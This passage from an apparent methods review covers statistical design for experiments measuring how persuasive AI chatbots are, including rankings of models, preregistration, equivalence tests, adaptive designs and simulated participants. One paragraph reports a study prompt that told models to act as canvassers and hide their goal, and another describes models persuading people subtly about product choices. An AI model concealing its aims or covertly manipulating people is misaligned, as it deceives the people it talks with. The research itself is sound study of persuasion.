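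This also reduces the apparent conflict with the largest conversational study, where the same information prompt added about 2.3 pp on average. With the five-point results converted to a 0–100 scale, the prompt added about 0.9 points across Chen and colleagues' models (interval 0.1 to 1.8). Without the GPT models, it added 2.3 points (1.4 to 3.3), almost the same as in the earlier study. That match is partly luck, since the decision to exclude the GPT models was based on the results. Earlier OpenAI models did not share the problem, and GPT-4.5 benefited from the prompt more than the August version of GPT-4o did.

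### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as speculation. The first is that they tested different models, which fits the pattern above. The second is that a separate study by Lin and colleagues measured the value of facts by forbidding a model to use them, which might have made the model worse in general. The second explanation can't account for the conflict with the largest study, which gave models the same information prompt that Chen and colleagues used.

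GPT might also have responded badly to a difference between the two prompts other than information. The plain prompt asks for concise replies in plain text. The information prompt doesn't, and it also tells the model to act as a canvasser and hide its goal. In one published conversation, a model introduces itself as an AI designed to persuade people on policy issues.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations in the second study from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasion strategies. GPT-5 urged people to take action, such as contacting a representative, more often with the plain prompt (average rating 1.8) than with the information prompt (1.2). Each extra point on this rating was associated with 0.38 points more attitude change. Multiplying 0.38 by the drop of 0.6 gives 0.23, close to GPT-5's actual loss of 0.20.

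That calculation probably gets some of the causation backwards. In one published example, the chatbot first says it is glad that the participant agrees, then tells them to contact their representatives. Calls to action may be common in successful conversations because models make them after people have already agreed. A technical fault also lost the GPT-4.1 conversations from the first study, so nobody can check whether that model changed in the same way.

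Ratings for named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with attitude change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, however, found that the average number of factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Both results can be true, because the first compares individual conversations and the second compares averages for groups that also differ in other ways. Still, GPT-5 with the information prompt scored 4.8 out of 5 for evidence and was one of the least persuasive combinations in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more facts mean more persuasion.

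### Rankings published since March 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used six models in their studies of political attitudes and describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. The Import AI newsletter's *Superpersuasion; self-sustaining AI; paths to ASI* (2026) summarises the order as Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 first, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding, based on older models, that Claude does well.

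However, the study was designed to compare AI with human experts and could not detect small differences among its six models. Its first two experiments had 6,489 conversations with unrestricted AI. Even with these split equally among the six models, the minimum detectable difference between two of them would be about 2 percentage points before any correction. The third experiment used only three of the models, so a ranking of all six relies partly on comparing people who were not randomly assigned between the models being compared.

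Every model in those attitude studies also used the information prompt, which may favour Claude over GPT. In Chen and colleagues' second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly ahead of GPT-5 with that prompt but not with the plain one, so a ranking based on one prompt may not hold with another.

Small experiments can show much larger gaps between models without supporting a ranking. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models on how well they influenced people's product choices, with about 80 people per model in each condition. When the models had to persuade subtly, their success rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, but no pair differed significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With 80 people per model, the minimum detectable difference is about 21 percentage points even before that correction, which is nearly the whole range.

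All of the political rankings above concern attitudes, and the order might be different for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), with 17,950 responses, found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 pp, but found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested real donations to charity, but only with Claude Opus 4.6. They had chosen that model for its results on attitudes, so another model might have raised more money.

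## Preregistration and what a null result can show

The p-value for the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 in Chen and colleagues' second experiment can be 0.02 or 0.78, depending on two analysis decisions. Researchers who make such decisions after seeing the data may favour whichever options give a clear result, often without noticing. Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers file a dated public plan of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they see the data.

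### What a plan has to fix

The table lists the main decisions in a comparison of several models. The entries are for an invented experiment with four models and a residual standard deviation of 16 points.

| Decision | Example of a specific entry |
|---|---|
| Contrasts | All six pairs of models, averaged over both prompts |
| Outcome scale | Mean of three answers from 0 to 100 |
| Covariates | Initial attitude, party and age |
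| Pooling method | Calculate the gap between two models on each issue, then average the gaps with equal weights |
| Exclusions | Remove people who fail an attention check before random assignment, and nobody afterwards |
| Sample size | 1,500 people per model, for 80% power to detect 2 pp after correction |
| Stopping rule | No analysis until the last participant has finished |
| Correction for multiple tests | Tukey's method at the 5% level |

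A vague entry in a preregistration, such as "adjust for demographics", allows many different analyses. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 is an example with two entries missing. The next table shows three ways to combine Chen and colleagues' four cells (combinations of issue and position). All three treat the published estimates as independent and make no correction for multiple tests.

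| Pooling method | Claude's lead, yes or no | Claude's lead, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average the leads within cells | 3.5 pp (p = 0.02) | 0.09 (p = 0.046) |
| Fixed effect: assume each model has one true effect in all cells, then subtract | 3.1 pp (p = 0.04) | 0.08 (p = 0.06) |
| Random effects: let each model's effect vary between cells, then subtract | 4.0 pp (p = 0.54) | 0.06 (p = 0.78) |

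Three of the six results are significant. If exclusions and covariates were also left open, with two options each, there would be 24 results to choose from.

This freedom also produces false positives. Suppose two models are equally persuasive and the estimates on the two outcome scales correlate at 0.7. A researcher who reports whichever scale gives a significant difference will find one about 8% of the time instead of 5%, and each further decision left open raises that rate.

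### Departures from the plan

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three of their studies and state which analyses they had planned. They planned to estimate the overall scaling slope, but not separate slopes for uniformly tuned models and models tuned by their developers. The separate slopes could still be right, but the researchers could also have split the models by, say, company or release date, and the p-value for the split they reported doesn't account for those alternatives. If researchers predicted the same difference in advance and then found it in a new experiment, that would be much stronger evidence.

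Chen and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they switched from fixed-effect to random-effects pooling, and say the results are robust to the choice. They publish estimates for each cell in enough detail to recalculate the planned fixed-effect analysis. The table gives persuasive effects on the yes-or-no outcome in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Fixed effect (planned) | Random effects (reported) |
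|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 (1.1) | 18.7 (5.1) |
| GPT-5 | 15.0 (1.1) | 15.6 (2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (1.1) | 14.7 (4.2) |
| Grok 4 | 11.4 (1.1) | 11.8 (3.0) |

The order is the same under both methods and no estimate changes by more than 1 pp, so the results are robust in that sense. However, the uncertainty is much larger under the reported method. Claude's lead over Grok is 6.3 pp with a standard error of 1.5 pp under the planned method (p < 0.001), and 6.9 pp with a standard error of 5.9 pp under the reported one (p = 0.24).

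The researchers had a good reason to switch. Fixed-effect pooling assumes that Claude was equally persuasive in all four cells, but the estimates of its effect varied far more than chance would produce. The planned method would have given Claude's effect an interval of 15.7 to 19.9 pp, which is much too narrow to predict how persuasive Claude would be on a new issue. But the planned method works better for comparisons between models, because most of the variation between cells affects all the models and cancels out.

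The switch made every difference between models less significant, so it doesn't look like a search for significant results. But readers now have to judge the choice of method on its merits, since they can no longer assume the researchers chose it before seeing the data. Disclosing the switch lets them do this, and publishing the estimates for each cell lets anyone check how much the choice matters.

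A second departure did less harm to the comparisons between models. When the minimum wage video failed to load in the first experiment, Chen and colleagues moved the people assigned to it into the control group. This doesn't affect those comparisons, because the control group cancels out when one model's effect is subtracted from another's. But the experiment lost a randomised comparison between models and a human persuader on the minimum wage.

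### How to test whether two models are about equally persuasive

A nonsignificant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally persuasive, because the confidence interval may still include differences large enough to matter. An equivalence test can show that any difference is probably smaller than a chosen size, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

Suppose model A scores 0.3 pp higher than model B, with a standard error of 0.7 pp. The test has four steps:

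1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect of interest, here 2 pp in either direction.
2. They test whether A could be worse than B by 2 pp or more. The estimate is 2.3 pp above −2 pp, or 3.3 standard errors.
3. They test whether A could be better than B by 2 pp or more. The estimate is 1.7 pp below 2 pp, or 2.4 standard errors.
4. If both distances are greater than 1.645 standard errors, they conclude that the models are equivalent within 2 pp.

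Each of the two tests is one-sided with a 5% error rate, so the threshold is 1.645 instead of 1.96. The researchers don't need to correct for running two tests, because they claim equivalence only if both are significant. They can get the same answer more quickly by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 pp.

Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence can give four combinations of results:

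| People per arm | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 2 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.3 pp | −3.6 to 4.2 | −3.0 to 3.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.3 pp | −1.1 to 1.7 | −0.9 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 3,200 | 1.2 pp | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 3.0 pp | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same estimate, and neither difference is significant, but only the second row is evidence that the models are similar. In the third row, model A is more persuasive, though by too little to matter under the chosen threshold.

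Showing that two equally persuasive models are equivalent within a given margin takes slightly more people than detecting a difference as large as that margin. If the residual standard deviation is 16 points, an experiment needs about 1,100 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 pp. If the models actually differ by 1 pp, it needs about 3,200 per arm.

Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the threshold. Almost any two models differ by less than 10 percentage points, so a researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the confidence interval could nearly always claim equivalence.

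### A null result with a threshold set in advance

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, studied whether chatbots influence people's politics even without instructions to persuade. In the first version of the paper, about 1,500 people gave their opinions on four policies, some of them after chatting with a model. Chatting made people 5 percentage points more likely to take the model's side, which the researchers had inferred from its answers to survey questions.

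A later version reports a new experiment with 1,523 people and newer models. The researchers used a held-out sample, counting only data collected after a fixed date, none of which they had seen while designing the study. For each of four topics, software assigned people to a three-minute chat or to no conversation. The chats were with a model instructed to argue a conservative or liberal position, a model that leaned conservative or liberal without such instructions, or a neutral model that presented both sides. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed a proposal.

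The results are odds ratios. The odds of supporting a proposal are the share of people who support it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio of 1 means the models made no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All persuasive and unsteered models | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | 3.5 pp |
| Unsteered models only | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | −0.2 pp |
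| Models told to argue, compared with unsteered models | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | 10.6 pp |

The preregistered smallest effect of interest was an odds ratio of 1.25 for each arm. The study compares conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones, which would push people in opposite directions, so the threshold for that contrast is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. The 90% interval for unsteered models runs from about 0.84 to 1.14, well inside the range from 0.64 to 1.56, so the result passes an equivalence test at the preregistered threshold.

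That threshold was lenient, though. An odds ratio of 1.56 is an effect of about 4 percentage points by the paper's own conversion. It is also larger than the pooled odds ratio of 1.48, which Aldahoul and colleagues describe as a bigger effect than that of typical campaign advertising. The interval is more informative than the threshold. Its upper end of 1.17 corresponds to only about 1.4 points, so an effect of 2 points is unlikely, but an effect of 0.8 points, which the researchers cite for the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race, remains possible.

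This null result also covers only how the models behaved in these chats. The researchers inferred each model's political leaning from structured questions, and a model that leans conservative on a survey might show little of that in a three-minute conversation. The study therefore doesn't show that slanted answers have no effect on readers.

The first experiment was also preregistered, so preregistration didn't guarantee that the experiment's effect of 5 percentage points would appear again. The two experiments used different models and calculated the effect differently, so it is hard to tell whether the first result was partly chance.

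The later plan also called for recruiting up to 2,000 people in waves of 500, and allowed the researchers to stop early only for futility, meaning that continuing was unlikely to produce a significant effect for unsteered models. They stopped at the 1,500-person check, when the estimated chance of success was practically zero. This rule can't create extra false positives, because researchers can't use it to stop early and claim an effect. But in studies that do stop early, estimates are slightly too low on average, because a study is more likely to stop when its early results happen to be weak.

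The plan also covered people who sat through a chat without writing anything. The main analysis kept all 391 of these cases, because dropping them would have removed uninterested people from the chat arms but not from the control group. A second analysis left them out, and the odds ratio for unsteered models changed only from 0.98 to 1.02.

The study's claim about the neutral model is weaker. Aldahoul and colleagues predicted in their plan that a balanced conversation would be equivalent to no conversation. The odds ratio was 1.03, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27. The equivalence test narrowly fails, because the whole interval must lie within the threshold and its upper end is just above the 1.25 they chose for a single arm. They still conclude that balanced conversations don't move people, noting that the interval includes 1.

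Based on the pilot, the researchers had predicted that models would move people about equally whether or not they argued against the person's own party. In the held-out sample, people moved less when the model argued against their party (p = 0.04 after correction). Because the plan was public, the researchers could not claim to have expected this, and they describe it as a reversal that needs replication.

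### Does a conversation persuade more than a single message?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversations over single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues later found a large one. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points (52%).

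Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration and one on teaching controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view, or in an assigned direction if the participant was neutral. It used one of four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn conversation with direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind. The researchers predicted that persuasiveness would increase in that order, but the first three approaches had similar effects and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

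Each approach had just over 300 people per experiment. Argyle and colleagues state that their design had enough power to detect differences of 2 pp or more. If that means 80% power in a single experiment, the residual standard deviation would be about 9 points. This is plausible, because their treatments moved people by only about 2.5 to 4 pp, and the control group in the largest conversational study had a residual standard deviation of about 10. If theirs was instead 16, as in the persuasive arms of the largest study, the minimum detectable difference would be 3.6 pp.

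Whether the earlier experiments could have detected the later result also depends on whether it carries over as an absolute or a relative difference. An advantage of 2.94 percentage points would have roughly doubled the persuasive effects in those experiments, but a 41% increase in a typical effect would be only about 1.3 points. The table shows the power to detect each.

| True advantage of conversation | Residual standard deviation | Power in one experiment | Power with both combined |
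|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 pp | 10 | 96% | over 99% |
| 2.94 pp | 16 | 63% | 90% |
| 1.3 pp | 10 | 37% | 63% |
| 1.3 pp | 16 | 17% | 30% |

Low power therefore probably doesn't explain why an advantage of nearly 3 percentage points failed to appear in both experiments. But it could easily have hidden a relative advantage of 41%, which is the more realistic comparison because all the effects were so small.

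Argyle and colleagues go further and argue that any gains from conversation or tailoring would have to be very small. Their power calculation alone can't establish that, because power describes what a design is likely to detect. The confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible given the data. For example, if the residual standard deviation was 10 and one experiment estimated a 0.5 pp advantage for conversation, the 95% interval would still extend to about 2.1 pp.

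The designs also differed in ways that could change the true advantage:

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Participants | US adults | UK adults |
| Issues | Two divisive issues | Ten issues with GPT-4o, 697 with GPT-4.5 |
| Conversation | Six turns, a few minutes at most | Seven turns and nine minutes on average |
| Instructions for conversations | Argue as strongly as possible while imitating ordinary citizens' persuasion, or interview the person | One of eight strategies, including facts and evidence |

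The instructions given to the model may matter most. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the model had the role of a persuasion expert both when it wrote generic messages and in direct conversations. For the conversations only, it also had to imitate citizens' ordinary attempts at persuasion and received the participant's background. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of conversation with the effects of different instructions and personalisation. In the motivational interviews, the model was not allowed to introduce new arguments, and the largest conversational study suggests that supplying information is one of the main ways models persuade.

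The two sets of results are compatible if conversation helps mainly when it gives a model time to present more evidence. Testing this would require varying the format and the amount of information separately. With a residual standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 1.3 pp advantage for conversation would take about 930 people per arm, three times as many as Argyle and colleagues had in each experiment.

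## Designs that need fewer participants

With factorial assignment, researchers can answer three questions about persuasion with as many participants as they would need to answer one in a separate experiment. Other designs reduce the number of participants by less, and some make a ranking of models less reliable. Most of the examples below assume a residual standard deviation of 16 points, so detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 4,000 people per arm.

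### Factorial assignment

Testing whether an information prompt, personalisation and reward modelling each make a model more persuasive would take 24,000 people in three separate experiments with 4,000 people per group. A factorial experiment needs only 8,000, because researchers randomly assign each feature independently and reuse the same people for all three comparisons. About half of them get the information prompt. The other two features are about equally common with and without that prompt, so they don't bias the comparison. The researchers then split the same 8,000 people by personalisation, and again by reward modelling.

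Hackenburg and colleagues used this design to test fine-tuning and reward modelling on the Llama models. Both estimates used all of the roughly 19,400 conversations and had standard errors of 0.22 pp. If they had compared only the unmodified models with the reward-modelled ones, they would have used half the conversations, and the standard error would have been 0.31 pp.

Factorial designs don't reduce the number of participants needed to detect interactions. Detecting that an information prompt's effect is 1 pp larger with personalisation, for example, still takes about 32,000 people. In the Llama experiment, the interaction between fine-tuning and reward modelling had a standard error of 0.44 pp, twice that of either main effect.

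A main effect is also an average over the other features, so it depends on which ones the researchers included. In the largest study, each model's score is an average over eight prompts, some of which made models less persuasive than simply asking them to persuade. Someone who only wants to know how two models compare when both use the information prompt can use only one in eight of the study's conversations, and would do better with an experiment that uses that prompt throughout.

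### How large the control group should be

The control group cancels out when researchers compare two models, so every person in it is wasted for that purpose. It matters when they want to know how persuasive each model is in absolute terms, because every one of those estimates uses the same control group. The best size for it is then

control group = people per model × √*k* × (*s*ᶜ/*s*)

where *k* is the number of models, *s*ᶜ is the residual standard deviation in the control group and *s* is the one in the model arms. With six models and equal standard deviations, the control group should be about 2.4 times as large as each model's arm. But control participants' answers vary less, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in the largest study, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

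The table divides 12,000 people between six models and a control group.

| People in control group | People per model | Detectable effect against control | Detectable difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | – | 1.4 pp |
| 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 2,400 | 1,600 | 1.3 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 pp | 2.0 pp |

A control group of 1,200 is nearly as good as one of 2,400 for measuring absolute effects, and it leaves more people for comparing models. Making the control group half the sample is worse for both purposes.

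Chen and colleagues' first experiment had about 2,000 people per model and 4,018 in the placebo group, which was larger partly because they added people whose campaign video had failed to load. If they had put 1,000 people in the placebo group and divided the rest among the models, the standard errors of the contrasts between models would have been about 15% smaller. Their second experiment had 1,224 placebo participants and about 1,230 per model, a better split for ranking the models.

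### Moving participants towards the best arms

Adaptive designs change the share of participants assigned to each arm while the experiment is running. The political scientists Molly Offer-Westort, Alexander Coppock and Donald Green examined them in *Adaptive Experimental Design* (2021). In a common version, Thompson sampling, researchers split the first wave of participants equally among the arms. They then calculate each arm's probability of being the best and assign the next wave in those proportions.

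The invented experiment with models A to D had 450 people per model and a residual standard deviation of 15 points. Given those results, model C has about an 86% chance of being the most persuasive and model A about 13%. If another 1,800 people were assigned in proportion to these chances, about 1,550 would talk with C, 240 with A and almost nobody with B or D.

| Contrast | Standard error, equal second wave | Standard error, adaptive second wave |
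|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.71 pp | 0.66 pp |
| A and B | 0.71 pp | 0.91 pp |
| B and D | 0.71 pp | 1.00 pp |

The adaptive wave measures the likely winner very precisely but hardly improves the comparison with its closest rival, because so few participants are assigned to the rival. Splitting the second wave equally between C and A would lower the standard error of that comparison to 0.58 pp. The adaptive wave does not improve the estimates for models at the bottom of the ranking.

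Ordinary averages are also biased in such a design. An arm that does badly by chance in the first wave gets few new participants, so its estimate stays low. An arm that does well by chance gets many, so its estimate falls back towards the true value. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of being assigned to their arm. A second-wave participant who had a 13% chance of talking with A counts for nearly eight people, and a first-wave participant counts for four. Large weights make estimates noisy, so researchers often set a minimum assignment probability for every arm.

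Offer-Westort and colleagues found that adaptive designs help most when one arm is clearly better than the others. That makes them a reasonable way to pick the best of 50 prompts, but a poor way to rank six models that may all be within 2 percentage points of each other.

### Stopping early

If researchers test for a difference after collecting each fifth of the data and stop as soon as p is below 0.05, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Sequential designs allow these early looks but require stronger evidence at each one, so the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. With one look halfway and one at the end, the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule requires p below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second.

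Suppose an experiment plans for 4,000 people per model. If the true difference is 1 pp, the experiment has about a 21% chance of stopping halfway and uses 3,600 people per model on average. If the true difference is 2 pp, it stops halfway 88% of the time and uses about 2,250. The stopping rule reduces power very little.

However, if an experiment stops halfway, its estimate must be at least 1.4 pp, even if the true difference is 1 pp. This is the winner's curse again, so an early stop is better evidence of which model is more persuasive than of how much more persuasive it is. Stopping early also saves fewer participants in a ranking, because an experiment with six models can't stop until it can tell the two closest models apart.

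### Models as judges and simulated participants

Replacing human participants with language models would make sample size almost irrelevant if the models responded to arguments as people do. In the evidence so far, their responses match people's only roughly.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested models as judges, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were right 54 to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Half the replies had been successful, but GLM-4.7 judged about a third persuasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about four fifths. The models agreed with each other more than with the human posters, so averaging several judges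 would leave much of the error.

Some of these errors could favour one persuader over another. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to persuade the model judges (0.91). If model A stays close to the user's words and model B introduces new ones, a judge might prefer A for a habit that makes it less persuasive to people. The evidence is less convincing for the paper's claim that the judges were more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points. The odds ratios were 1.06 for people and 1.05 for the judges, and only the judges' was significant.

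Model judges do better when asked which of two arguments seems more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. But an argument that people call persuasive doesn't necessarily change their minds.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. The models needed the person's real initial view because they couldn't infer it from demographics and personality. Even with it, the models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people found convincing.

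Five of the six models showed no significant bias in their average final answer. But even for GPT-5-Mini, the least biased of them, the interval for the bias extends to about 0.08 on a five-point scale, or 2 points on a 0–100 scale. An error that size would hide most of the differences between persuasive models.

Agreement with average effects in human experiments can be misleading too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 contrasts from an archive of survey experiments. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81, and 58 passed a test of equivalence to the real effects within 0.20 standard deviations. But for 42 of those 58, a prediction of no effect would also have passed. GPT-4 did have some predictive ability, because it passed on 16 contrasts where predicting zero failed, and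 fewer than two would be expected by chance. Still, 0.20 standard deviations is more than 5 points if attitudes have a standard deviation of 27, so even those 16 passes provide little information about a gap of 1 or 2 points.

Simulations can underestimate or overestimate the size of an effect. When Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reconstruct experiments on climate norms, its simulated participants changed their beliefs about the norms by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated effects were several times too large. A researcher who used the best simulations to plan a study would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, but would need 21 to 145 to detect the human effects. With a seventh of the necessary sample, power falls from 80% to about 18%.

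### Combining simulated and human responses

Prediction-powered inference uses simulated responses without assuming that they are right. For each model, the estimate is

average prediction in a large group + average of (real answer − prediction) among the human participants

If the simulated Anna ends at 58 and the real Anna at 56, she contributes −2 to the second part. The first part is precise because it is easy to generate many predictions, and the second part removes their average error.

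Suppose models A and B are equally persuasive, but a simulation overestimates how persuasive A's long replies are and puts A 1 pp ahead. With 100,000 simulated responses per model and the same spread as human answers, the standard error would be only 0.07 pp, so the false lead would look certain, and adding more responses wouldn't remove it. By contrast, an error of 3 pp that affected both models equally would cancel out of the comparison. Prediction-powered inference uses human data to correct the simulated estimate. If the human participants show no gap where the simulation predicts 1 pp, the correction is about −1 pp and the combined estimate is close to zero. This works only if people have talked with both models, so human data on last year's models can't correct a simulation's errors about a new one.

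The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between predictions and real answers within an arm. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with *n* human participants and predictions for another *N* people, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ² × *N*/(*n* + *N*). The effective sample size is therefore

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

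With 3,000 human participants per model, 9,000 additional predictions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000/0.8125, or about 3,700. The table shows the limit this size approaches as the number of predictions grows.

| Correlation | Reduction in human participants needed | Effective size of 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3% | 3,080 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4,000 |
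| 0.7 | 49% | 5,900 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 15,800 |

Researchers already adjust for participants' initial attitudes, so a simulation's predictions reduce the number of participants needed only to the extent that they explain the variation that remains after that adjustment. The raw correlation between predicted and final attitudes can overstate this reduction. For example, a simulation that simply repeated everyone's initial attitude might correlate with their final attitude at 0.8, which would suggest a 64% reduction, but it would add nothing to the existing adjustment.

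That remaining correlation may be low. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) added predictions from three language models to data from real survey experiments, using a method that stays valid even if the predictions are biased. With 75 participants, the method needed up to 20% fewer people to match the standard estimator's precision. As samples grew towards 200, the gain over ordinary covariate adjustment levelled off at a 2 to 3% reduction in variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Newer models may predict better, and a pilot study can measure the correlation beforehand. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for dividing a budget between people and predictions.

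### Linking studies as models are replaced

By the time a large comparison is published, developers have usually replaced some of its models. Repeating one model in every wave of experiments, as an anchor, lets researchers compare models that were never in the same wave:

new − old = (new − anchor in wave 2) − (old − anchor in wave 1)

This estimate contains the sampling error of four arms instead of two, because the anchor is measured twice. With 4,000 people in each arm, the standard error is 0.51 pp instead of 0.36 pp, and the minimum detectable difference is 1.4 pp. Reducing that difference to 1 pp takes 8,000 people in each of the four arms, or 32,000 in total, compared with 8,000 for a direct comparison. An anchor therefore saves money only when several new models share it or when the old data already exist.

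Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both of their experiments, in August and November 2025. On the two combinations of issue and position that appeared in both, its effect changed by an average of −1.1 percentage points, with an interval from about −4.2 to 2.0, so this comparison could have missed a shift of several points between the waves. Even a stable score for Grok would not have made the waves comparable, because in November it was tested only on people who disagreed with the position it argued for.

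A control group can also link waves, and its participants' answers vary less, but it only corrects for changes that happen without any persuasion. If November's participants were harder to persuade than August's, an anchor model would probably detect the difference, but a control group wouldn't.

The anchor must stay the same across studies. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by about 3 pp, so a commercial model's name is not enough to identify it. An open model whose files the researchers keep is safer, and a second anchor provides a check. Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies shared two possible anchors, Llama 405B and the August version of GPT-4o. Llama's persuasive effect relative to GPT-4o's fell by 1.2 pp between the studies, with an interval from −2.6 to 0.3 pp. That might be chance, or the change of issues might have affected the two models differently,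 in which case the choice of anchor would alter the results.

### A budget for six models

Conversations in the largest study lasted nine minutes on average. Allowing six more for consent, attitude questions and a debrief gives a 15-minute session. If participants earn £9 an hour, in line with what Prolific has recommended, and the platform adds a fee of one third, each participant costs £3.00. The figures below leave out staff time and the charges for using the models.

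| Aim | People per model | Total people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 1 pp for one pair chosen in advance, with all six models tested | 4,000 | 24,000 | £72,000 |
| Detect 1 pp for any of the 15 pairs, with Tukey's correction | 7,000 | 42,000 | £126,000 |
| Detect 1 pp between a reference model and each of the other five | 9,680 for the reference, 4,330 for the others | 31,300 | £94,000 |
| Detect 2 pp for any of the 15 pairs, with Tukey's correction | 1,750 | 10,500 | £31,500 |

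The design in each row has 80% power for each comparison separately. The third row uses the Bonferroni correction for five tests and puts extra people in the reference arm, which is part of all five comparisons. A control group of 2,000 would add £6,000 to the cost of any design. If 3% of people leave after assignment, as in the largest study, the design in the second row needs about 43,300 recruits and costs up to £130,000.

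A factorial design can test a second factor without adding participants. If half of the 42,000 people in the second row talked with a model using the information prompt and half with one using a plain prompt, the experiment could also detect an average prompt effect of about 0.4 pp. But for any given pair of models, it could only detect whether the gap between them differed between prompts if the difference were at least about 1.5 pp, even before correcting for multiple tests. Adding simulated predictions would reduce the required sample by about 1,100 people (£3,300) if their correlation were 0.16, and by 10,500 people (£31,500) if it were 0.5.

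Recruiting enough people may be harder than paying them. The largest study used about 42,000 people in Britain over five months, which is as many as the second row needs for a single ranking. One solution is to have each person talk with two models about different issues, in random order. This would take 21,000 people and cost about £109,000, including the extra 11 minutes per session. The second conversation may go differently, though, because by then people may be tired or have realised that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.
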